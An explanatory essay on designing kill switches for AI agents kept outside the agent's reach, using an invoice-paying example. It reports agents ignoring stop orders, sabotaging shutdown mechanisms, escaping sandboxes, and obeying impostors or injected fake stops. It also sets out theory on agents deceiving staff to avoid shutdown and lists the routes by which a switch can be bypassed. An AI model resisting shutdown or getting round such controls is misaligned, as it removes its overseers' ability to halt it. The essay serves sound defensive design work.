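# Kill switches for AI agents: keeping shutdown mechanisms outside the system's own access

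## What is a kill switch for an AI agent, and what does it have to stop?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can use tools and work through a job over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle paperwork. A kill switch for an agent is any mechanism that lets an authorised person or system halt it or remove its power to act. The term comes from machinery, where it means a switch that shuts off a machine in an emergency when there is no time for the usual shutdown.

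In July 2026, two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to halt them. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company.

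Writers disagree on what a kill switch should do. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which proposes a benchmark for kill switches, defines one as a way to halt a task in progress before a harmful action completes. According to TechTarget, a trade publication, a kill switch may also revoke the agent's credentials (the keys, passwords and tokens that let it use a service) or isolate it from the rest of a company's systems. An agent can still have its bank login after its task is halted, or continue the task after losing the login.

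### The parts of a running agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness assembles a prompt and sends it over the network to an inference endpoint, the address of a server that runs the model. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a request, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

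The model produces only text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) bases its security design on this, arguing that harness code should treat the model's reply as an untrusted party's request, which other software may refuse.

A hypothetical company uses an agent to read invoices and pay suppliers. The agent's harness runs on a company server, and its model runs at an outside provider's endpoint. The agent has started two sub-agents, which each do part of its task. One runs on the same server and extracts amounts and account numbers from scanned invoices. The other runs in a rented cloud container with its own copy of the harness and submits payments to the bank, using a bank token that is valid for 60 minutes from 14:00. One payment is already queued at the bank for release at 16:00. A separate scheduling service will start a new run at 02:00, on whatever machine is free, to process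 the evening's post.

To make a payment, the model chooses the supplier and the sum, the harness turns that choice into a tool call, and the tool formats and sends the request. The host machine provides the computing power and network connection. The token makes the bank accept the request, and the queue holds the instruction until the bank acts on it. A kill switch has to remove at least one of these parts, and the choice of which part to remove matters a good deal.

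Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the command-line tool that ships with it, so tools that a user connects through MCP, a common protocol for plugging in outside services, have to enforce their own limits. Runs can also begin without a person. Joshi lists schedules and other agents among the triggers that can start a harness when nobody is watching.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) counts an action as having happened once it passes its commit point, after which the tool cannot take it back by itself, as when a mail server accepts an email for delivery or a request captures a payment. By that test, the invoice agent's queued payment has already happened, although no money will move until 16:00, because the bank has the instruction and only the bank can cancel it.

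### What factories mean by an emergency stop

An orderly shutdown closes a machine's systems in sequence and leaves it undamaged. An emergency stop accepts some damage in exchange for speed. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), an international standard that now has a newer edition, a single human action must set it off. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, and no start command may work until somebody resets it by hand. The standard also forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safety measures. (The same goes for agents: a spending limit on the bank account does work that no button can do.)

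Cutting the power is one of several ways to stop a machine. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes three stop categories from a US industrial standard. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power, while category 2 does the same but leaves the power on. ISO allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergencies.

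A controlled stop is needed because an abrupt one can leave a task unfinished in a way that causes harm. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires machinery such as cranes to be designed so that a load cannot fall freely when the power fails or the operator stops work. Stopping an agent abruptly can cause similar problems. If someone kills the invoice agent after the bank accepts a payment but before the agent records it in the ledger, the next run may treat the invoice as unpaid and pay it again.

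A dead man's switch works the other way round. A train driver holds down a handle or pedal, and the train brakes if the driver lets go, so nobody has to notice the emergency. The 60-minute bank token is a weak form of this, since it expires at 15:00 unless something renews it. Speaking to IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommended such time-limited credentials so that agents do not run indefinitely.

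The device can fail because the signal can continue after the person is incapacitated. In the 2003 Waterfall rail accident near Sydney, the driver had a fatal heart attack, and his slumped body kept the pedal down. A harness that automatically renews its own bank token has the same fault.

Engineers usually wire an emergency-stop button so that current flows through it in normal running and a broken wire stops the machine. This design is generally called fail-closed, meaning that the system refuses the action when the control is missing or broken. TechTarget similarly recommends that agents drop into a locked or limited mode if the kill switch loses its network connection to them. Otherwise, a network fault that blocks the stop command leaves the agent running.

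### Six ways to stop an agent

**Pausing** suspends the agent and keeps everything it needs to resume. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that each run in Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted service, stores its history and sandbox state so that long work can pause and resume. Pausing does not invalidate credentials. A pause resembles a category 2 stop, in which the machine is still but the power stays on.

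**Cancelling** abandons the task. Joshi lists what a Stop button must then handle, including running tools, sub-agents, retries and approval requests still open on somebody's screen. If those requests stay open, a late click on "Allow" can run a step after the stop. In Joshi's own harness, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced a report that the command had aborted, but in all three runs the command kept going and finished its work. The test shows that a report of cancellation can be false, but it is little evidence of how common the fault is, because it covered one harness in one mode and was run by the harness's builder.

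**Ending a process** kills the running program, but it may not end the agent's run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps the log of each run outside the harness. When a harness crashes, a new one can start, read the log and resume from the last event. This makes the system more reliable, but an operator who kills the harness also has to stop whatever restarts it.

**Revoking authority** invalidates a credential or permission before it expires. The program keeps running, but the service rejects its requests. The hard part is knowing which credentials to revoke. Anthropic warns that an attacker who obtains the tokens in an agent's environment can start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. Revoking the bank token would not prevent this.

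**Quarantining a machine** cuts its network connections while leaving its memory and disk for investigators. (TechTarget also uses the word for pausing a single session, which is a much milder thing.)

**Withdrawing a model** means that the provider stops serving it. This can stop every agent that depends on the model, including agents that nobody wanted to stop, and IT Brew points out that critical services could go down with them. Withdrawal may also fail to stop an agent, because users can change the endpoint in Codex, and Joshi treats switching to a backup model as an ordinary part of harness design.

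Now suppose that at 14:10 an accounts clerk spots a forged account number on an invoice and reaches for one of these.

| Stop at 14:10 | What it ends | What can still move money |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the main agent | Its next step | The payment sub-agent, until the token expires at 15:00; the queued payment; the 02:00 run |
| Cancel the task | Whatever the harness passes the cancellation on to | A bank request already under way; the queued payment; the 02:00 run |
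| End the harness process on the server | The main agent and the invoice-reading sub-agent | The payment sub-agent; the queued payment; the 02:00 run |
| Revoke the bank token | New requests with that token, once the bank refuses it | The queued payment; the 02:00 run, which gets a token of its own |
| Quarantine the server | All contact between the server and the outside | The payment sub-agent; the queued payment; the 02:00 run, on another machine |
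| Withdraw the model | The next step of every agent that uses it | A bank request already under way; the queued payment; the 02:00 run, if its harness has a backup model |

The queued payment appears in every row. Even if the clerk applied all six stops together, the money would still leave at 16:00, because none of them cancels an instruction the bank already holds. Work that an agent has already handed on needs a separate stop.

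### Who has to obey the stop

Stops can also be in-band or out-of-band. An in-band stop is a text or signal that the agent must read and choose to obey, such as a chat message telling it to stop paying invoices. An out-of-band stop removes something the agent needs, through a path the agent cannot alter or block. For example, a bank can refuse a revoked token regardless of what the model writes next.

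The term "external" can mislead here. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* uses it for a switch that acts only through the agent's surroundings, by placing text in web pages or tool outputs that the agent will read. This may be the only option for someone facing a stranger's agent without access to its software. But the text works only if it induces the model to halt, so the switch is an in-band stop. It uses the same route as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

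TechTarget recommends putting the switch in a control plane, meaning the systems and accounts that start, configure, authorise and stop agents, separate from those where agents work. It argues that an agent able to ignore a stop command will do so. The article offers no evidence for this, but the recommendation holds even if there is only a chance that an agent will carry on, whether through a model's error or because of an attacker's instructions.

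A Stop button that signals the harness is harder to classify. The model never reads the signal, but harness code has to act on it, so the button depends on the agent if the agent can edit that code.

### What "stopped" would mean

A programmer might consider the invoice agent stopped when the model receives no more prompts. A systems administrator would probably check whether any of its processes are still running. A security officer would probably check whether its credentials still work, while the clerk wants no more payments to go out.

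According to Khan, operators expect that once the person who cancelled a run has seen the stop take effect, that run will have no further effects, which is close to the clerk's view. This covers the payment sub-agent but arguably not the 02:00 job, which is a new run. The factory rule about resets helps with that job: nothing the stop has halted should start again until a person allows it.

The agent must not be able to interfere with the kill switch, and the switch must be able to block every path through which the agent, or anything it has started, can have an effect. Khan built a gate outside the agent that admits or refuses each action. Its guarantees apply only if every action with outside effects passes through the gate, a condition called complete mediation.

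A switch can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose the company installs a button in a separate cloud account that the agent cannot log in to, and the button kills the harness on the server. The agent cannot tamper with the button, but after someone presses it, the payment sub-agent keeps paying until 15:00. Or suppose an engineer writes a script that ends both sub-agents, revokes the token, asks the bank to drop the queued payment and deletes the night job. The script covers everything, but it sits on the company server under the same account as the agent, and an agent that can edit files there can edit the script.

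## Why is telling the agent to stop not enough?

The simplest kill switch for the invoice agent is a chat message telling it to stop paying. This takes no engineering, and a cooperative agent may well comply, but a company can't rely on it, for three reasons. Some agents would better achieve their own goals by continuing. The message is also just one more piece of text in a conversation mostly about the task. And the agent often can't tell who sent it.

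### What an agent gains by carrying on

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, such a system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault. Any agents it creates must also be corrigible.

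One argument concerns agents that always choose the action with the highest expected score on some goal. Such an agent would achieve less of almost any goal if it stopped running, so it has a reason to keep running even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

Soares and colleagues proved that rewarding the agent for shutting down when somebody presses the button can make things worse if the reward is badly set. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that finishing the invoices is worth 10 points to the agent, and there is an even chance that somebody presses the button. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by misleading the staff, but the finished invoices are then worth only 9 points. If the reward for shutting down is 5 points, the agent averages 7.5 points by being honest and 8.6 by misleading the staff. It does better by misleading them whenever the reward is below 7.75. Above 10.25, it would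 do better by getting itself switched off, if it could raise the chance of a press to 90% with the same 1-point loss.

Between those two figures the agent leaves the button alone, but the safe range shrinks as the agent loses fewer points for manipulation. If it loses only 0.1 points, the range runs from 9.775 to 10.025. In their simplest model, Soares and colleagues make the agent indifferent to the button by setting the reward equal to the best score available without a shutdown (10 here). An indifferent agent has no reason to tamper with the button. But because it also has no reason to repair a broken one, it falls short of their own definition, and they left the problem open.

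Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) deals with agents that learn by trial and error, which may learn to avoid interruptions because interruptions reduce their reward. They proved that some standard learning algorithms don't learn to do this and that others need only a small change. Their result is about what agents learn from interruptions over time, so it doesn't tell us how a language model will respond to a stop message halfway through a job. In his 2024 paper on the shutdown problem, Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even to their own detriment. A designer who wants an agent to leave the button alone therefore has to give up at least one of those conditions.

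*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, offers a more hopeful answer by making the agent unsure what people want. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a human who may switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4, and the human can tell which.

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off yields 0.
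- Deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action only when it is bad.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, since the human knows something it does not.

This result depends on the robot's doubt and the human's judgement. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly blocks it one time in five, deferring yields 8 on average and acting yields 10. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds more generally that a robot certain of the action's value gains from asking only if the human is rational, meaning that the human always picks the better option. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human makes mistakes, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

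A robot that is unsure can tolerate some human error. If the first robot's human errs one time in five in both directions, deferring still yields 4, against 2 for acting. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers as long as it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the human. But the agent that most needs stopping is one that is badly and confidently wrong, and under this rule it won't defer.

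Soares and colleagues had already raised a different objection, that uncertainty helps only if the agent is uncertain about the right question. They imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging.

None of this shows that present-day language models resist shutdown, because the proofs are about idealised agents and language models may not behave like them. Soares and colleagues expected trouble only from agents capable enough to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code. I take the theory as a reason not to assume compliance, but we still need to know how often real agents comply.

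### One more text in the conversation

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, described how she had failed to stop an agent. She was running it on a Mac mini with OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The workflow had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox (Goldman, 2026). In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explains that she then pointed the agent at her real inbox and told it to suggest deletions but take no action until she said so. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses an old conversation so that it still fits in the amount of text the model can take in, and her instruction to wait was lost.

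The agent began deleting. Her screenshot shows that she asked what was going on at 6:00 pm and ordered it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it kept issuing delete commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. The agent apologised and promised not to do it again, but that promise was just text in a conversation, and a later compaction could lose it too.

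Compaction explains why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why three new orders had no effect. The posts don't make clear whether the model read the orders and carried on, or the harness held them back until the run was over. Either way, the deletions continued until Yue used a stop that didn't need the agent's cooperation.

In a small experiment, Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often agents stop when told to. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini logged in to a server to do a routine health check. After the first or second command, each agent received a notice to halt and issue no further commands. In 20 runs the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, and in another 20 it arrived as a message in the conversation.

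No agent obeyed the stop notice in any of the 40 runs. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the job. The agents never mentioned the notice when it was in the command output, and although they always acknowledged it when it was in the conversation, they still finished the check. Putting the notice somewhere more visible therefore made no difference to whether these two models obeyed.

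Other models did better on the same set-up, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopping in 16 of 20 runs. Timing also mattered. Four models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs when a notice at login told them to stay out, before they had begun any work. GPT-4o-mini, which never stopped mid-task, withdrew every time at login.

Munirathinam also built a filter into the harness that ends the loop as soon as the halt notice appears in a tool's output. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, a result guaranteed by the design because the model never gets another turn. When the same models had to stop on their own in the same task, they did so in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini's.

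The samples are small, and GPT-4o was an old model by the time the study appeared. The health check was also short and harmless, so some agents may have been finishing the task rather than defying the order. That would be a fairly mild failure on a health check, but the invoice agent could make several more payments if it finished its task after being told to stop.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a much larger scale. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request to stop and noted what the model did next. The recordings came from two sets of test problems, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six wordings of the request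 and ten cut-off points, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Given these options, they failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any of the three. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights anyone can download, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

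How well a request to stop worked depended on its wording. On SWE-bench, the least effective request was a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text) and must terminate. Instead of stopping, Kimi K3 responded to one such warning by writing that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

These rates are much better than Munirathinam's, but they don't measure how often a stop button would fail. The researchers blocked the proposed commands, so an answer of "terminate" shows what the model chose, not that any process ended. The test also begins only after the request arrives, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score. All the tasks were software work. On the two benchmarks, outside language models judged the transcripts very likely to be tests, and models can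 behave differently when they recognise a test.

### An obedient agent obeys strangers

Making agents more obedient would not solve the problem, because people other than the operator can also write "stop". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the red button beside an escalator to show that a stop can fail because nobody presses it when they should, or because somebody presses it without cause and the sudden halt injures people. Munirathinam's filter is open to the second failure, since it would presumably end the loop just as promptly if an attacker had written the halt notice into the tool's output.

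In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make live OpenClaw agents misbehave on a private chat server. One researcher changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel the researcher and the agent had already been using, the agent noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused. In a new private channel, the agent had no record of that exchange and accepted the impostor as its owner.

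According to the summary of the case, the agent obeyed the impostor's order to shut down the system, though the screenshot's caption describes only the start of preparations. The impostor also got the agent to delete the files that held its memory and instructions. Recording the owner's fixed user ID in the agent's instructions would have helped here, but not every channel provides an ID that the agent can trust.

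In another case, a stranger influenced the agent without needing a disguise. The agent had named this person, a researcher, in a public post without permission, and the researcher used that offence to pressure it until it agreed to leave the server and stop answering people. The agent then announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever somebody new addressed it, because it had no means of halting its own processing. Its owner undid the agreement with one message. Shapira and colleagues were looking for possible failures, not measuring how often they occur, but the case shows that even an agent that agrees to stop may have no way to do so.

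Biyani and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. In a smaller set of runs, they removed the signature check, so the stop order arrived as plain text. Separately, they hid a fake stop order, which the agent should ignore, in the files and query results it reads for its task. The table gives their results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Real stop not obeyed, no signature check | Real stop not obeyed, check available | Fake stops obeyed, no check |
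|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |

Without a check on whether a stop request was real, the models that most often obeyed real requests were mostly the ones that also obeyed fakes. Gemini obeyed nearly all the real requests and 26 of the 32 fakes. Qwen obeyed none of the fakes but ignored almost half of the real requests. DeepSeek did reasonably well on both, so the trade-off doesn't hold for every model, but 32 fakes per model is a small sample.

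The signature check seems to help a lot, as Fable 5 went from ignoring 23% of real stops to ignoring none. Some of that gain may have come from the instructions rather than the signature, because the same set-up also included a warning that a stop might arrive and directions for responding to it. A valid signature shows who sent the order, but the model can still disobey it. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had asked for a check and learned that the request was genuine.

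Sometimes a stranger has a good reason to stop an agent. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how well an "external" kill switch, which is only text on a web page, halts a harmful agent. The researchers gave web agents 550 harmful prompts and placed one of four stopping texts on the second page each agent opened. The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4, Qwen3.6 and a Qwen variant with its safety training removed.

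Leaving out runs in which the agent had already refused the task, the best text, which a learning algorithm had selected from many candidates, halted agents 47.1% of the time on average. The rate was 46.3% for a handwritten command to halt, 22.6% for a legal warning, and 3.7% for a machine-optimised string of characters. Averaged over the four texts, the halt rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4. When the agent's own instructions said to ignore such messages, the best text's halt rate fell to 16.4%. Anyone running a harmful agent on purpose can add that instruction.

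The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of 250 harmless tasks normally, 22% with the best text on the page, and 0.8% with the handwritten command. These figures come from single runs on web agents, and the harmless tasks used only one model. The halt rates are upper bounds because the researchers made sure the agent saw the text, which a real website can't guarantee.

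### Motive or ambiguity?

In tests, some models have interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down. They may have put the task, or their own continued running, ahead of the order. Or they may have received conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one.

The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary non-compliance comes from ambiguity or from a drive to complete the task. Biyani and colleagues note that a model may mistake an unverified stop request for an attack, and on Terminal-Bench 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. On SWE-chat, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses accepted the order but then used the command for postponing, which looks more like a slip than resistance. However, about a quarter of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat openly put the task first. Munirathinam also attributes non-compliance to a drive to complete the task,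 because agents that had plainly noticed the halt notice still carried on.

A model's stated reason is weak evidence of why it did something, and many responses gave no reason. At most, the data probably show that unclear authority causes much of the non-compliance and that some remains once the authority is clear. A tendency to submit nearly finished work would be enough to explain the rest, without any wish to survive. The cause matters for how developers train models, but less for someone choosing a kill switch, because the payments go out either way.

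### Why cooperation is still worth having

Training agents to stop when asked is still useful, even if a company needs a switch that works without the agent's consent, because a cooperating agent can finish tidily in a way that cutting its connection doesn't allow. Munirathinam's halt notice allows an agent to take the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state, after which it should report what it has done. The invoice agent, for example, might record in the ledger a payment the bank has just accepted. It could also list the sub-agents it has started.

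Soares and colleagues argue that it is unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but can't, since a clever enough one may find a way around restraints that looked solid. In their view, a kill switch is no substitute for an agent with no incentive to resist shutdown. That seems right as a long-term aim, but nobody can yet verify that an agent has no such incentive, and companies are already letting agents spend money.

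The clerk could send the stop message and give the agent, say, thirty seconds to tidy up, after which the bank refuses its token whatever the agent has replied. If the forged account number suggests that an attacker is steering the agent, the clerk should skip the message and have the token refused immediately, because thirty seconds is long enough to send another payment. Somebody will then have to reconcile the ledger with the bank statement by hand.

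## What puts a switch outside the agent's access?

Having the bank refuse the agent's token works only if the agent can't interfere with whatever makes the bank refuse. That includes more than the shutdown button. Someone has to notice the forged account number, log in and press the button. A program then has to receive the press, find the right token and tell the bank to refuse it, and nothing may issue the agent a new token afterwards. An agent that can interfere with any of these steps can defeat the switch, perhaps by accident while tidying up a configuration file.

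### A test for every link

A switch is outside the agent's access only if the agent cannot change, block, forge or reverse any link between a person's decision and the halt, including whatever keeps the agent halted afterwards. The agent must also be unable to do so through anything it controls, such as its sub-agents, its credentials, the files it can write and the programs that act on those files. A reviewer can test a switch by listing every link and checking each one for both direct and indirect access.

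Suppose the company has a stop button on a web page, with a small program behind it that tells the bank to refuse the token.

| Link | In the invoice company | How the agent might have access |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The clerk sees something wrong and decides to press | The agent writes the daily summary that the clerk relies on |
| Keys | The clerk's login to the stop page | Password resets go to a mailbox that the agent reads for invoices |
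| Configuration | The list of tokens that the button covers | The agent can edit the list, or obtain a token that isn't on it |
| Signal path | The network between the page, the program and the bank | The signal passes through a server that the agent manages |
| Component that acts | The program that calls the bank, and the bank's own check | The program runs under the agent's account |
| Log | The record of who pressed and what the bank replied | The agent can write to the log, so it could record a stop that never happened |
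| Restart path | Whatever issues tokens and starts new runs | The harness requests a new token automatically |

The trigger is probably the hardest link to secure, because someone has to order the stop, and an agent nearly always influences what people know about its work. Perez gives the example of a 2014 gas release that killed four workers at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. Alarms had reached the control room, but the staff misread them. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary could miss a fraud in the same way, so the company should also give the clerk the bank's own list of payments.

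Permissions need checking at more than one level. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) ask whether a user named O'Hara could get at a certain file in any way. Checking whether he has access now isn't enough, because he may be able to change the list of people who do, or change who may edit that list, and so on upwards. Similarly, the invoice agent may have no permission to edit the stop program but be able to grant itself that permission. The checking can end only at something that only people can change, such as the owner's login to the cloud account, and only if the agent has no route to that login either.

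### The reference monitor

This idea goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which a panel of experts prepared for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence was a barrier around the machine and its users, but the panel worried about a malicious user already inside it, with a legitimate account and the ability to write and run programs. Many AI agents have the same kind of access, whether or not anything malicious is directing them.

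The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson requires it to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

Anderson counts any program that is allowed to skip the monitor as part of the security apparatus, so it must be tamper-proof and testable too. At the invoice company, the service that starts the 02:00 run is part of the kill switch if it can start an agent whose payments don't pass through the gate, although its owner may think of it as a timer.

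The size requirement is just as hard to meet. The report describes a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but mostly suspended that check while the operating system was working on a program's behalf. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely. A stop control that depends on a large agent harness working correctly has the same weakness.

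The requirement that nothing may bypass the check is usually called complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder's version requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor can hold an agent to a set of rules whatever the model proposes. The proof assumes that the monitor intercepts every effect and interprets each one correctly, but it assumes nothing about how the model behaves. This is useful because engineers can look for ways around the monitor more easily than they can predict what a model will do.

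A gate can still miss some actions. Khan, whose gate also relies on complete mediation, enforces it by controlling the network, but warns that this doesn't cover effects that leave without network traffic, such as a file on a shared disk that another program acts on. If the invoice agent can save a payment file in a folder that the accounting software uploads to the bank each night, a gate on the agent's network connection won't intercept the payment.

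### From the same prompt to another organisation

The company could put its switch at various distances from the agent. The closest place is the agent's own prompt, as a rule such as "stop if the clerk tells you to". The model itself then has to carry out the shutdown, so the switch fails the test however careful the wording is. Moving the rule to the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages, may not help either. Perez summarises experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was there.

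A check that runs in the same process as the harness doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) puts its monitor in that process, at the point where the agent calls a tool. The monitor can use information that an outside gate might not have, such as which message led to a payment and whether anyone approved it.

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) argue in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* that an agent can always reach a control that sits in its own process. This is a fair description of an agent that can run commands or edit code, as coding agents usually can. It seems too strong for an agent whose only two tools read invoices and submit payments, because the model's text can't reach the harness's code unless one of those tools has a flaw.

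The next step, making the switch a separate program on the same machine, achieves little if the program runs under the agent's own user account, because the agent could edit it like the engineer's stop script. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. According to Perez, some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Perez cautions that studies of this kind use stylised situations and that models often suspect a test. The studies show that a model may interfere with a switch it can access, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

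A better arrangement on one machine is to run the agent inside an isolation layer and keep the control outside it. In *Kairos* (2026), a monitor on the host machine checks everything that enters or leaves the layer, which has no other channel. The monitor therefore doesn't rely on the agent declaring its actions through tool calls, but it does rely on the isolation, which can fail. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, and some 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems. The initial account, which later reports replaced, described a single system.

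Moving the switch to another machine in the same cloud account protects it from such an escape, but the agent may still be able to reach it through the account's permissions. The invoice agent needs permission to rent containers for its sub-agents. If that permission came with a broad administrator role, the agent may also be able to delete the machine that runs the switch. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) addresses this by giving agents no standing privileges. Every route for changing the cloud account accepts only the credential held by a broker, a separate program that carries out only authorised requests. Tests of the switch then need to cover the broker and the people who administer the account.

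A switch in a separate trust domain has its own account, keys and administrators, and none of the agent's credentials work there. A single overly broad permission therefore doesn't give the agent control of the switch. Two accounts still form a single trust domain, however, if the same administrator login opens both and the agent can get that login.

The bank is even further outside the agent's access because it belongs to another organisation. The agent can't edit the bank's software to make it accept a token it has refused. But the agent might still be able to impersonate the company, either by forging a message to the bank saying that the alarm was false or by using the company's login to request a new token. The bank therefore needs a way to recognise the people who may lift the stop, such as calling a number it already has on file.

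Moving the switch further from the agent also limits what it can stop, since an outside organisation can usually block only what passes through it. The bank can refuse payments, but it can't stop the agent from emailing suppliers or altering the ledger. A company will probably want one switch close enough to halt everything the agent does and another at the bank in case the first fails.

### When the agent works on its own switch

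Suppose the company also has a coding agent that maintains the repository (the store of source code) from which the company deploys its stop program. The program runs in a separate trust domain where the agent has no login. But if the company automatically deploys whatever enters the repository, the agent controls what the program does. It has access to the switch through the configuration and the component that acts, although a diagram of the running system would show the agent and the switch as separate.

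Anderson's panel dealt with a human version of this problem. The outside manufacturers who maintained the operating system could have inserted a hidden way past the controls, so the panel wanted all the security functions kept in a few small modules, written in a secure environment by people with full security clearance. The tools that turned the source code into a running program also needed checking.

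The equivalent for a kill switch would be a separate repository that the agent cannot write to, with a person reading and signing every release. Dobrin and Chmiel fix the routes through their control at compile time, so an operator must recompile and redeploy it to add one. This helps only if the operator is a person who reads the change, not an automatic process that the agent can trigger.

The other hard case is an agent that works in the clerk's logged-in browser, which is a convenient way to give it access to supplier websites. The bank and the stop page can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the clerk's. As Anderson points out, a reference monitor depends on the system positively identifying every user at all times, and here it can't. Revoking the agent's access also revokes the clerk's, which may include the ability to press stop. The agent needs its own account, and the stop should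 require something outside the shared session, such as a login on the clerk's phone.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises University of California, Berkeley guidelines on managing the risks of AI agents. The guidelines recommend emergency shutdowns and safeguards against circumvention, but the essay objects that they don't explain how a shutdown mechanism would still work if an agent tried to get around it. It adds that an agent could do this without bad intent, by treating the shutdown as one more obstacle to its goal. The essay proposes requiring a person to authorise sensitive steps in advance and limiting how much an agent can do or spend.

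That is a fair criticism of any guidance that calls for a tamper-proof switch without explaining how to build one. But the essay takes its remedies from its author's own catalogue of controls and includes no tests of them. Despite its title, it also covers little about agents that literally write their own policy.

Agents choose tools and ask for permissions as they work, so companies will want rules that can change during a run. If an invoice agent can propose a higher spending limit and another program approves it automatically, the gate that checks its spending will enforce a limit the agent chose. A safer rule lets the agent tighten its own limits at any time but requires a person to loosen them.

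### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

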